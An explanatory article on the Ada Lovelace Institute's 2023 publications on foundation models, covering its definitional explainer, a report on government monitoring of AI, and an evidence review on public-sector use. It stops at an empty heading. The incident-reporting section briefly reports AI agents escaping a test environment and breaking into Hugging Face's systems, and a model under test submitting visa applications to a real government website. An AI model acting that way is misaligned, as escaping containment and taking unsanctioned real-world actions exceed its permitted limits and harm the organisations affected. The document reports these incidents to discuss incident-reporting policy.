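# The Ada Lovelace Institute's work on foundation models in 2023

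## What is the Ada Lovelace Institute, and what did it mean by a foundation model?

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. In 2023 it published several pieces on foundation models, the large, adaptable AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. These included an explainer that defined the models, a report on how the UK government could monitor AI, and a briefing and evidence review on using the models in public services. *Regulating AI in the UK* set out the institute's views on legislation. The institute also criticised the scope of the government's November AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

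### The institute before 2023

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. It committed £5 million, according to the institute's prospectus, *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society* (2018). The founding partners named on the institute's *About* page are mostly learned or research bodies, such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, but they also include techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The institute's mission is to make data and AI work for people and society, by which it means that the benefits should be distributed justly and equitably.

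In its *Strategy 2021–24* (2021), the institute ruled out private-sector funding and consultancy work for companies. It accepts public money for particular projects. The NHS AI Lab paid for research on impact assessment, and a government department later supported the institute's project on the *Evaluation of foundation models* through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

Carly Kind, director since 2019, went on maternity leave in 2023. The institute announced in *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) that Bennett, a data scientist and founding board member, would cover from May to December. Kind then became Australia's Privacy Commissioner, which the Nuffield Foundation announced in *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, and Bennett stayed on until Gaia Marcus became director in June 2024. Bennett was therefore in charge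 from the explainer to the Bletchley summit. The chair also changed in 2023. The computer scientist Wendy Hall had begun a three-year term in June 2020, according to the University of Southampton's *Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020).

Much of the earlier work concerned biometrics, the use of faces and other bodily data to identify or classify people. The institute ran a national survey on facial recognition in 2019. It then convened a Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 members of the public spent more than 300 hours in discussion, as Kind recalled in *The Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022* (2022). In 2022 it published a legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder, along with its own call for new legislation. The institute also worked on algorithmic impact assessment, in which an organisation works out whom a system could harm or benefit before deploying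 it. It had joined the debate over general AI law with *Regulate to innovate* (November 2021), which appears in a list of publications it sent to the United Nations. Also in 2021, it opened an office in Brussels to work on the European Union's AI Act, whose vocabulary shaped how the institute first wrote about foundation models.

### ChatGPT and the government's response

OpenAI, a US company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The institute noted in its evidence review, *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023), that ChatGPT gained 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. Brian Tarran recalled in *AI and digital ethics in 2023* (2023) that his notes from a techUK ethics summit, held days after the release, mentioned ChatGPT only twice. One of those mentions recorded Andrew Strait of the institute expressing concern. Kind's preview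 of the institute's research for the coming year, published on 20 December 2022, covered public participation, genomics, the legacy of COVID-19 technologies and public attitudes to AI, but did not mention ChatGPT or foundation models.

The AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, sent ministers a memo on the subject that same month. It followed up in April 2023 with a briefing by Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). They warned that a few large companies dominated the field because of the resources it required, and that without national capability the UK risked a technology gap that would be harder to close later. They wanted this capability to serve seven functions, including rigorous testing, responsible research practice, economic growth and national security. Hall, who was still chairing the institute, was one of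 the five members of the subgroup behind the briefing.

The government had published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023. It proposed that existing regulators each deal with AI in their own sector, supported by central functions such as horizon scanning (a systematic search for emerging developments and risks). The government also created a Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. King's Institute for AI, in its *Annual Report 2023* (2023), put the initial funding at £100 million and dated the announcement to June. Lawrence and colleagues gave the date as March, which must be right for the original announcement, since they were already welcoming the Taskforce in April.

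### From "general-purpose AI" to "foundation model"

In February 2023 the institute's blog was still using the EU's term, "general-purpose AI" (GPAI). Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, writing in a personal capacity in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (2023), mentioned "foundation models" only as another name for it. The EU term came from a 2021 amendment to the draft AI Act. It addressed a legal problem, because European product law assumes that a product has an intended purpose, and a model that people can put to hundreds of uses has no single one.

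By the end of June, "foundation models" had replaced "GPAI" as the core term. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the institute, kept "GPAI" only for quotations and for places where an explanation needed it. The institute explained the change later in the year, in a note on terminology in the evidence review. It had started with "general-purpose AI" because of the draft Act, but found that usage was inconsistent and still changing. It settled on the Stanford term partly to suit its audience, since the UK government had adopted that term in its policy papers and in the Taskforce's mission statement.

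The institute explained its change of term but does not appear to have announced a change of priorities. Its 2021 strategy, then still in force, does not mention foundation models. However, one of the strategy's six goals was to anticipate "emerging cognitive technologies", and it set aside capacity for quick responses to current debates, so work on foundation models needed no new mandate. In her introduction to the institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025), Marcus listed the "explosion of generative AI and foundation models" as one of several shifts since 2018 and wrote that the core mission had not changed. Any turn towards foundation models in 2023 therefore has to be inferred from what the institute published.

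### The July 2023 explainer

The institute published *What is a foundation model?* on 17 July 2023. It wanted the public, policymakers, industry and the media to share a vocabulary, and it described the paper as a snapshot of terms that would soon change.

The Ada Lovelace Institute defined foundation models as AI models "designed to produce a wide and general variety of outputs". They can work as products in their own right or as a base for other applications. The name came from researchers at Stanford University, who popularised it in 2021. They defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to many downstream tasks. In self-supervision, the model learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of the data, such as the next word in a sentence, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Developers often adapt a model by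 fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This works because the model can reuse patterns learned on one task for another, which is called transfer learning.

Foundation models differ from narrow AI, which a developer builds for one task and one context. The Ada Lovelace Institute's example of narrow AI was a bank's model for predicting whether a loan applicant will default, which the bank could not also use as a customer chatbot. The difference matters for regulation because the benefits and harms of a system with open-ended uses are harder to foresee.

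Foundation models overlap with two better-known categories, generative AI and large language models, but match neither exactly. Generative AI produces content such as text, images or sound. Some of it is narrow, in that the networks behind many Instagram filters and deepfakes, in use since 2014, do only one kind of job. Large language models have at least hundreds of millions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and are trained on billions of words. Most foundation models in 2023 were built on them, though some developers were training theirs on vision or robotics instead.

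The institute was more cautious about the terms "frontier model" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). People used "frontier model" for the most powerful foundation models of the moment, so the models it covered changed as newer ones arrived, and there was no agreed test for which ones qualified. Some used the amount of computing power spent on training, or compute, as a proxy because it is measurable and roughly tracks capability. AGI was a goal of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but its definitions conflict. Microsoft researchers required abilities "at or above human-level". The international standards bodies ISO and IEC required only a "satisfactory level of performance" across a broad range of tasks in one definition, but their explanation of it extended this to every task a human can perform. The institute stated flatly that no existing model could count as AGI, which depends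 on the stricter reading, since GPT-4 would arguably have met the looser wording.

In the institute's account, how a developer releases a model matters as much as what the model can do. Some developers keep a model in-house, as Google DeepMind did with Gato. Others offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model running on the provider's servers and receive the answers. API customers may be able to fine-tune the model but cannot fundamentally change it. With open-source release, anyone can download all or part of the model, modify it and pass it on under a licence. Models with similar abilities can be released in different ways. For example, OpenAI offered its image generator DALL·E through an API, while Stability AI and RunwayML released Stable Diffusion openly.

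In February, Küspert and colleagues had set out the trade-off between providing a model through an API and releasing it openly. A provider with an API can watch for misuse, cut off access and charge for use, but control stays with the most powerful companies, and customers may be unable to examine the model properly. Open release lets a wider community inspect and improve a model, provided they have the computing power to run it. It also removes the guardrails, and Küspert and colleagues pointed to sexist and racist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images.

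### A fault in GPT-4, followed down the chain

The institute preferred to show who does what with a supply chain, which it drew as a set of layers in the evidence review. GPT-4 and Duolingo Max show how the layers fit together. GPT-4 is the OpenAI model that the institute used as its standard example, and Duolingo Max is a version of the language-learning app Duolingo.

The chain begins upstream with the data layer, where companies gather and clean huge amounts of text and images, much of it scraped from the internet. In the compute layer, a company supplies the processing power, which costs millions of pounds for each training run. In the developer layer, OpenAI designs and trains GPT-4. In the host layer, a company runs the finished model and gives others access to it, which OpenAI does through its API. Everything after the host layer is downstream. In the application layer, Duolingo has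 used GPT-4 to build a role-play conversation and an "explain my answer" button. The users are Duolingo's learners. One company can work in several layers, as OpenAI does here.

Suppose GPT-4 has learned a wrong rule about the French subjunctive from its training data. When a learner presses the button, Duolingo's software sends the answer to GPT-4, and the wrong rule comes back as the explanation. Duolingo can test for such errors, rewrite its instructions to the model or filter the replies, but it cannot correct GPT-4 itself. Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo and Microsoft's Bing Chat also run on GPT-4, so a student who checks the rule with either of them may get the same wrong explanation. By contrast, a fault in the bank's loan model affects only the bank's applicants.

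The institute wrote that errors in a foundation model "may impact" what others build on it. This was more careful than a statement it quoted from European civil society groups, that "any failure present in the foundation will be present in the downstream uses". A failure does carry over, but it may not cause harm in every use. Virtual Volunteer, an assistant for blind and partially sighted people that also runs on GPT-4, would have the same grammatical fault, but its users might never encounter it. How easily a fault can be repaired also depends on how the model was released. If OpenAI corrects the model behind its API, the correction can reach every application that calls it, whereas a developer who has released a model openly cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

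The approach in the UK's white paper, as Brown described it, concentrated on companies that supply products and services containing AI, which in this example means Duolingo. Such a company may lack the information or the power to deal with a fault that began earlier in the supply chain. Brown wanted regulators to require that essential information be passed down the chain, and that companies have ways to report problems back up to whoever could fix them.

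### How well the definition holds

The definition rests on generality and scale, and neither sets a firm boundary. The institute acknowledged that generality could refer to a model's abilities, its range of uses, the breadth of its tasks or the types of output it produces. A model can be general in one of these senses but not another. DALL·E produces only images, though of almost anything, and the institute listed it as a foundation model in one place and as an application built on a foundation model in another. Google's BERT, an older language model, is also hard to classify. Developers have adapted it to many tasks, including the analysis of biomedical text, so it easily meets the Stanford definition, but it fits much less well with a definition based on a wide variety of outputs.

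Scale is easier to measure than generality, but it may not remain a defining characteristic of foundation models. The institute called it one in the explainer, but wrote in the evidence review a few months later that future foundation models might need less data and compute than models in 2023. There was already some evidence for this. Küspert and colleagues noted that developers had released smaller models with similar performance in 2022, although even these were orders of magnitude larger than single-purpose systems. Without scale, the definition would rest on generality, which is a matter of degree.

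This is a minor problem for a shared vocabulary, because GPT-4 counts as a foundation model on any reading of the definition and the bank's loan model does not. It is a bigger problem for a law, because a company with a borderline model needs to know whether it has legal duties.

The institute revised the explainer in July 2024, with a new supply chain diagram that marked out the stages of development, pre-deployment and deployment and added "affected persons". This addition fills a gap, because the chain in the 2023 version ended with the user. When an employer uses an AI tool to sort job applications, the employer is the user, but the applicants bear the consequences of the tool's mistakes and may never use it themselves.

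The institute has kept "foundation model" as its core term, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the "general-purpose AI model". Article 3 defines this as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition mentions large-scale self-supervised training as typical but doesn't require it, so it would still apply if the scale of training changed, as the institute thought possible. The Act also separates the model from the "general-purpose AI system" built on it, a distinction that the 2023 drafts had blurred. The definition applies however a provider releases the model, although open-source providers are exempt from some of the duties. The Act doesn't define "frontier model". Its nearest equivalent is a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk", and it presumes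 that a model has the capabilities for that label once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the European Commission can change as the technology develops. In 2023 the institute had been cautious about using training compute as a proxy for capability.

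## How did it want the government to monitor AI?

In July 2023, the same month as the explainer, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Keeping an eye on AI*, a report on how ministers and regulators could keep track of AI. Elliot Jones wrote it, with contributions from Jenny Brennan, Connor Dunlop and Andrew Strait. Jones argued that the UK government had no systematic way to follow developments in AI. The central functions proposed in the March white paper would take more than a year to put in place, so Jones wanted the government to start at once with small pilot projects.

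The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport paid for the work through UK Research and Innovation, which also supplied the "initial hypotheses and output requests". The institute said the recommendations were not government policy. The research questions were mostly about how the government should monitor AI, rather than whether it should.

Jones reviewed existing literature, running keyword searches on Google Scholar and on Elicit, a research tool, then following up the references in the papers found and looking for other work by the same authors. Jones did not conduct interviews or trials, and much of the evidence on what works comes from finance, data protection and workplace safety. According to the dates in the footnotes, Jones consulted a handful of sources in early February 2023 and most of the rest between 16 and 29 March, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The report could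 therefore use GPT-4 as an example, but most of the literature it drew on was older than the model.

### Why the government needed its own data

The main analogy was with inflation statistics, which reduce thousands of prices to a single figure that the public can follow and policymakers can act on. Jones thought AI monitoring could condense information from many sectors in a similar way. The report defined measurement as collecting information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement in a common format so that changes become visible.

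Much of this came from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at the AI company Anthropic. They had already used the inflation example, defined both terms and recommended starting with pilots. They also predicted that governments without such data would be surprised by harmful uses of AI and then legislate in a hurry.

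However, Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to study published research and test products that any customer could buy, and did not want governments to have privileged access to companies' internal information. This was a reasonable plan in 2021, when AI researchers published much of their work. It looked weaker by March 2023, when OpenAI, citing competition and safety, released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, training compute, training data construction or training method. Jones accepted that a company might have good reasons to withhold such details, but did not think the company should be the one to decide. The report therefore considered making some disclosure compulsory.

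The inflation analogy is limited because economists broadly agree on what a price index should measure, and there is no agreed equivalent for AI. The institute was still asking for shared metrics in 2026, in research on public-sector AI covered in Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

Jones also suggested that better intelligence about other countries' AI would help governments avoid an unnecessary race to deploy it. That might be true if a government finds that its rivals are far behind, but one that finds it is losing could just as easily speed up.

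### What to measure, and who was already doing it

Jones listed five kinds of information that the government could collect:

- inputs to AI systems, such as the compute used to train a model
- facts about the model and its data, such as the number of parameters
- the processes that developers and deployers follow, such as which tests they ran and how the system scored
- direct outputs and outcomes, such as the number of users or of documented accidents
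- externalities, which are side effects on other people or on society, such as carbon emissions or users losing skills they no longer practise.

The first two are the easiest to count but the least informative about how AI affects people. Developers' own test results didn't supply the missing information, because most of the standard tests, or benchmarks, measured accuracy, and there were no consistent ones for bias or wider social effects. A system can also get a misleadingly high score if the test questions were in its training data.

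Seven existing trackers monitored some aspects of AI. Three published broad annual overviews: the *State of AI Report* by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, Stanford's AI Index, and the European Commission's AI Watch, which focused on Europe. Benaich and Hogarth also kept an index of large computing clusters, but updated it irregularly. Epoch, a non-profit research group, had a database of more than 500 notable models going back to 1950, including estimates of compute and cost where developers had published no figures. The AI Incident Database collected reports of AI failures, mostly from the news. Metaculus combined many people's forecasts about AI, although a 2021 analysis had found that its forecasters tended to expect developments too early.

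Jones found that these projects depended heavily on what companies chose to publish or journalists noticed. Epoch could not see unreleased models. The AI Incident Database was likely to include spectacular public failures but miss minor faults that affected many people. Some trackers also relied on volunteers or small organisations that might not continue the work.

A government could fill some of these gaps because it can compel disclosure and keep commercial secrets. It could require developers to report their compute and training data in a standard form, and make cloud companies ask for this documentation before renting out computing power for training. If companies did not volunteer the information, it could legally require them to disclose it for systems above some threshold of risk. Jones did not want central government to collect everything, since sector regulators understand the context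 better. The medicines regulator, for example, already deals with the makers of diagnostic devices.

### Eight mechanisms for regulators

Jones compared eight ways regulators could get information about AI in their own sectors. The table shows whether each works before or after deployment, with the figures and limits Jones gave.

| Mechanism | Before or after deployment | What regulators would gain | Costs and limits |
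| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards for model cards and datasheets, which document a model and its data | Before | Comparable facts about systems and their limitations | More paperwork for developers; hard to enforce on companies that operate mainly abroad |
| Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision | Before | Early sight of new products | Took 18 months to develop in one developing economy and typically take at least six in high-income countries; almost two-thirds of regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources needed |
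| Multi-agency advisory services | Before | Advance notice of products from start-ups seeking advice | Resource-intensive; agencies must share information |
| Inspection and audit | After | Evidence of how a system behaves in use | Regulators could audit only a fraction of systems |
| Whistleblower protections | After | Information about hidden wrongdoing | Depend on individuals coming forward |
| Whistleblower rewards | After | Reports from staff who would otherwise stay silent | UK rewards of up to £100,000 for reporting cartels; in 2014 two UK financial regulators said there was no evidence that rewards produced more or better disclosures |
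| Incident reporting | After | Patterns in accidents and misuse | Companies may under-report; data protection law, one model for it, allows 72 hours to report a breach |
| An ombudsman | After | Complaints from the public | Major UK schemes have budgets from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million |

Mechanisms used before deployment are poorly suited to foundation models, because sandboxes and advisory services mostly attract start-ups, while a few large companies build the models. Audit looks more promising if regulators concentrate on high-risk or poorly understood systems, as Jones recommended. In a survey that Jones cited, auditors said their main obstacles were companies that did not want an audit and a lack of enforcement powers. A regulator with legal powers could overcome both. An ombudsman can also get results without a new AI law. In 2018 Sweden's Equality Ombudsman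 investigated how a state-owned bank's algorithm assessed the credit risk of people over 60, and the bank changed its rules.

### Why foundation models needed a central function

Only two of the report's 39 pages deal directly with foundation models, but they raise a difficulty for its eight mechanisms. These work best when a regulator can trace a problem to a company in its own sector, but a single foundation model may be used in products across many sectors.

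In a hypothetical case, a clinic, a bank and a school use the same model, which sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises documents. The clinic's summary of a patient's records says "should take penicillin" instead of "should not take penicillin". The bank's chatbot tells a customer that a non-refundable fee is refundable, and the school's revision notes state that antibiotics kill viruses. The medicines regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority and the schools inspectorate might each hear about a few strange errors in one product. They would have little reason to suspect a shared cause, and if they did, each would have to question the developer separately.

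Jones proposed a central body that would gather such concerns from regulators, look for problems that recur across sectors and deal directly with the developers. In this example, it could combine the three complaints, send the developer one request for information and share the answer with all three regulators.

This would work only if somebody had recorded which model each product used. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop took up this problem in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). They argued for combining information on where companies have integrated a model, how people use the applications, and what incidents and impacts follow. Dunlop had contributed to Jones's report.

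Jones proposed an addition to regulation by sector, which has its own advantages. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment, argues that the sector-led approach had already produced several new initiatives suited to their contexts. A central body that took over the regulators' work could lose their knowledge of those contexts.

### The three pilots

The first of the three pilots was a national repository of harms and failures caused by AI. It would resemble the AI Incident Database but also include incidents known to regulators but not to the public.

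In support, Jones cited a survey in which 96% of 51 experts from frontier AI labs, academia and civil society thought that the labs should report accidents and near misses to the relevant public authorities. That figure is less impressive in context, because the experts supported most of the practices in the survey. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) covered 50 practices, of which 49 had majority support, and average support was 85.2%. The question was also narrower than Jones's proposal, since it concerned reporting by a few frontier labs, while the repository would cover AI systems of every kind.

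In the second pilot, the government would regularly collect data on how much compute organisations were using and expected to need. It could draw on company accounts, import duties, export controls and information that companies volunteered. Compute is easier to track than talent or data, and Jones considered it a promising proxy for high-risk capabilities.

Jones conceded that more efficient training, specialised models or new designs could weaken the link between compute and capability. The link between compute and harm is weaker still. Jones cited OpenAI research as finding a direct relationship between a language model's compute and its potential impact. That 2020 paper, by Kaplan and colleagues, measured how well models predicted text, but a model's impact also depends on who uses it and for what. Import records can show how many chips enter the UK, but little about a model trained in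 the United States that millions of British people use.

In the third and simplest pilot, the government would ask developers to tell it voluntarily when they planned a large training run, so that policymakers had time to prepare for a more capable model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research, and Jones wanted to build on that promise.

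A request works best with companies that already want to cooperate. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the new AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing advanced models, could not get access to some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of a November 2023 agreement.

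### What the UK built

The central function arrived sooner than Jones had feared. In November 2023, eight months after the white paper, Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) described a Central AI Risk Function as "recently established". In February 2024 the UK government confirmed in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that it was recruiting a team for cross-sector risk assessment and monitoring. It had also launched a pilot advisory service run by four regulators, similar to the multi-agency services Jones had listed. HTN's *Government shares plans for regulatory work around AI including plans to launch* (2024) reported that regulators would get £10 million to develop their capabilities and that the government planned a "single source of truth" on AI risks.

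The risk function still existed in September 2026, but its access to information was limited. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) encouraged departments to log the AI risks they found and share them with the risk function. This was voluntary and concerned the government's own use of AI. Most dealings with model developers went to the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Jones had wanted one body to do this work, but the UK divided it between two. Markson reported, however, that the institute would pass information to the risk function.

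The government did not build the incident repository. In *AI incident reporting*, a mid-2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane found that the responsible department still had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. He suggested a pilot database within the central function, close to what Jones had proposed a year earlier. Regulators could have begun by pooling the reports they already had, so a lack of legal powers does not fully explain the delay.

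Incident reporting became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In October, the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would look at how serious incidents and near misses could be identified and reported, as part of its work on a cyber security bill. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in the UK's safety framework.

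The other two pilots do not appear to have gone ahead in the form Jones proposed. The nearest thing to regular official monitoring of AI in the economy is an observatory sponsored by the AI Security Institute. Whittaker, in *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?*, explained that the observatory tracks what public companies disclose about AI in their annual reports. This helps to follow adoption, but it relies on companies' own accounts, as the private trackers did in 2023.

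### Duties in other jurisdictions

Some other jurisdictions require incident reporting, with mixed results. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones might not be.

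The US federal government was still working out its system in late 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, described how a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. Anthropic reported this itself. A White House task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

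Other governments have adopted versions of the training-run notice. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which can be before training ends. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report planned training of the largest models, and companies to report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

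### The question of legal powers

Jones left open whether the government could monitor AI with its existing powers and companies' goodwill, or would need new legislation. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had not introduced them by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Parliament had given ministers some powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly aimed at illegal AI-generated content, but ministers had not used them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents.

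Jones had also recognised that UK information-gathering powers often don't extend abroad, where developers do much of the frontier work. Ministers have since used a similar point against legislation. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The risk may be real if the law lets the government block a release, since a developer could decide that the British market was not worth the trouble. The objection is weaker against a duty to report incidents, which burdens a company much less and which OpenAI has already had to meet in the EU, although the EU is a much larger market.

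## What did it advise on using foundation models in public services?

The government was a potential customer for foundation models as well as their regulator. In October 2023 the institute published two documents on how public bodies should use them, both called *Foundation models in the public sector*. One was a ten-page policy briefing for policymakers and public-sector leaders. It took its material from the other, an evidence review of more than 80 pages by Elliot Jones, who had also written the monitoring report. The review came out on 12 October, according to Cloisters, the barristers' chambers whose members contributed a legal survey.

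### How Jones gathered the evidence

Jones read academic papers, news stories and government transparency documents. Jones also held two expert roundtables, one with government product teams and one with people from industry, civil society and universities, and drew on meetings held by other organisations, including one in June 2023 about generative AI in London councils.

This method was good for finding out what officials and suppliers were planning and what worried them. It could not establish how many officials used ChatGPT, or whether any tool gave correct answers, because Jones did not survey staff or test systems. Jones recognised that government participants might keep to agreed positions and outside experts might have preconceptions. Of the 18 people the Ada Lovelace Institute thanked for contributing, five worked for technology or consulting companies, including Palantir and Faculty,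 which supply AI to the government. The list includes nobody from a trade union or a group representing service users.

The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters, who run the AI Law Consultancy, carried out the legal survey between 27 June and 19 July 2023. With a colleague, they searched two legal databases for terms such as "foundation model" and "generative AI", and then searched the websites of public bodies. No UK statute or regulation used any of the newer terms, and the few that mentioned AI mostly did so in narrow fields such as export control. Data protection and equality law still applied to foundation models, because they apply whatever technology an organisation uses. But Allen and Masters were concerned that a regulator without clear powers over AI could act and then lose in court for exceeding its authority.

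They also found 21 public bodies that had considered the newer kinds of AI, and nearly 40 that apparently had not, which they called "alarming". The second count is less reliable. It included the Central Digital and Data Office, which had issued guidance on generative AI to all civil servants on 29 June. The survey credited that guidance to the Cabinet Office, its parent department. Other bodies may have been working on the subject without publishing anything.

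### Who was using the models, and for what

Local authority leaders said that many of their staff already used ChatGPT or Google's Bard informally. One had found this out at a staff away day. By February 2023, other departments were reportedly asking the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether civil servants could use ChatGPT to help write briefings. The department urged caution but did not say no. The June guidance similarly allowed civil servants to use public chatbots, but they must never enter sensitive, classified or personal information. They could not ask ChatGPT to draft a paper on a change of policy, because they would have to type in the new policy first.

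Authorised use was limited to demonstrations, prototypes and proofs of concept. Nobody at the roundtables knew of a live system available to large numbers of civil servants or the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute grouped the proposed uses into document analysis (such as reviewing contracts and case files), decision support (such as catching errors in policy drafts), answering public enquiries, and managing knowledge spread across databases. It called the expected benefits "unproven" and speculative, which was fair when there was no live system to measure. Industry representatives said some public-sector clients saw the models as "magic" and feared missing out.

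The public was less interested in some of these uses than officials were. In research that the UK government (2023) published in September, participants were most positive about uses that helped the public directly, such as health research, but thought drafting ministerial briefings mostly benefited civil servants and ministers. Apart from answering enquiries, the proposed uses were largely internal.

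### Comparing a chatbot with the alternatives

The institute mainly advised public bodies to compare any proposed use of foundation models with more mature alternatives, which might work better, cost less or carry fewer risks. It said they should judge the options by the Nolan Principles of Public Life, which apply to everyone who holds public office in the UK. The seven principles are selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body, had concluded that AI posed a particular challenge to openness, accountability and objectivity.

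The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested comparing a chatbot for public enquiries with a narrow AI system or a human employee. For example, a carer might ask a council's benefits chatbot whether she will lose money by taking a part-time job. A chatbot built on a foundation model can handle a question in her own words and reply at midnight. It may also present last year's earnings limit as current, leading her to turn down a job she could have taken. A narrow system could ask her fixed questions and apply the current rules. Officials could trace a mistake to a particular rule and correct it, but the system would be little help if her circumstances did not fit its questions. A human adviser might discover that she has a disabled son and could claim another benefit, but advisers also make mistakes, cost more and are unavailable at night.

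The narrow system does best on objectivity, because the same facts always produce the same answer. A chatbot's answer can vary with the wording of the question, and Jones noted that foundation models generally perform worse in less widely spoken languages and dialects. The narrow system also does well on openness, because the council can publish the system's rules. The council can hold its own adviser accountable for bad advice, but a chatbot's mistake might be the fault of the council, the company that built the chatbot or the developer of the model. The council might therefore use a foundation model to find the right official page, a narrow system to do the calculation and an adviser for difficult cases. Using a foundation model to find pages is close to the first pilot Jones suggested, a chatbot that helps people find published government documents.

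The Nolan Principles are standards of conduct for people, and don't specify how many wrong answers are acceptable or how to weigh errors against cost. A chatbot should also be compared with the service residents get now. If the carer would otherwise wait three weeks for an adviser, a chatbot that is usually right may be an improvement. Jones accepted that a public body might need to run a pilot before it could make this comparison.

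Some roundtable participants thought officials were too focused on efficiency. A department might, for example, use AI to speed up punitive welfare practices when it could use the same technology to find people who are not claiming benefits they are entitled to.

### Buying, building and "BritGPT"

A public body that chose to use a foundation model could buy access to one, build its own or do both. The institute suggested that public bodies be "fast followers", adopting a technology once others have tried and tested it. David Eaves, an academic at University College London, had proposed this, citing the early years of the Government Digital Service as an example.

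Buying is quicker than building, but a product designed for many kinds of client may not suit public services, which handle more sensitive data and have to explain important decisions. Buying can also lead to lock-in, where a department depends so heavily on one supplier's data formats and cloud hosting that it cannot easily switch. Jones wanted departments to look for interoperable standards when buying, so they could change suppliers later.

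Others wanted the UK to build its own large language model, often called "BritGPT". Jones cited proposals by Haydn Belfield for the group Labour for the Long Term and by Shabbir Merali and Ali Merali for the think tank Onward. Supporters argued that the government would own a safe model tailored to public services, and many wanted to develop it with private companies. Belfield also warned that relying on foreign-owned cloud computing made the government vulnerable, for example to price rises and damaged undersea cables. The AI Council had made a broader case for national capability in its April briefing.

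Many of these proposals involved spending between £200 million and £1 billion over the next couple of years. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought it unlikely that a rival to GPT-4 would bring significant public benefits at a proportionate cost. It published no calculation to support this judgement, but the judgement was reasonable because a national model would soon fall behind commercial models unless the government kept paying to improve it. Supporters had a stronger point about sensitive data. However, a department could get much of the same control by running an open-source model on its own servers, which was one of the examples Jones gave the roundtables. The institute was more interested in public support for applications that the market neglected.

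### Six kinds of risk

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had sorted the risks of language models into six categories. Jones applied these categories to foundation models in public services.

| Risk category | Example in public services |
| --- | --- |
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Draft documents use ethnic minorities too often in case studies of violent crime |
| Information hazards | A recruitment tool infers an applicant's religion from a covering letter |
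| Misinformation | A chatbot leads people to miss benefits they could claim |
| Malicious uses | Someone floods a public consultation with generated responses |
| Human–computer interaction | People confide in a chatbot about their mental health, and the public body passes this on to another service |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Staff who answer enquiries lose their jobs, or people without internet access get a worse service |

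The last risk was a practical one, since an earlier survey by the institute had found that 14% of respondents had no internet access. Most of the other examples were hypothetical, and Jones did not estimate how likely they were. The categories are therefore more useful for drawing up questions for suppliers than for deciding which risks deserve the most money. Jones thought that model developers were best placed to deal with many of the problems during training, and that public bodies could use procurement to put pressure on them.

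### Nine measures

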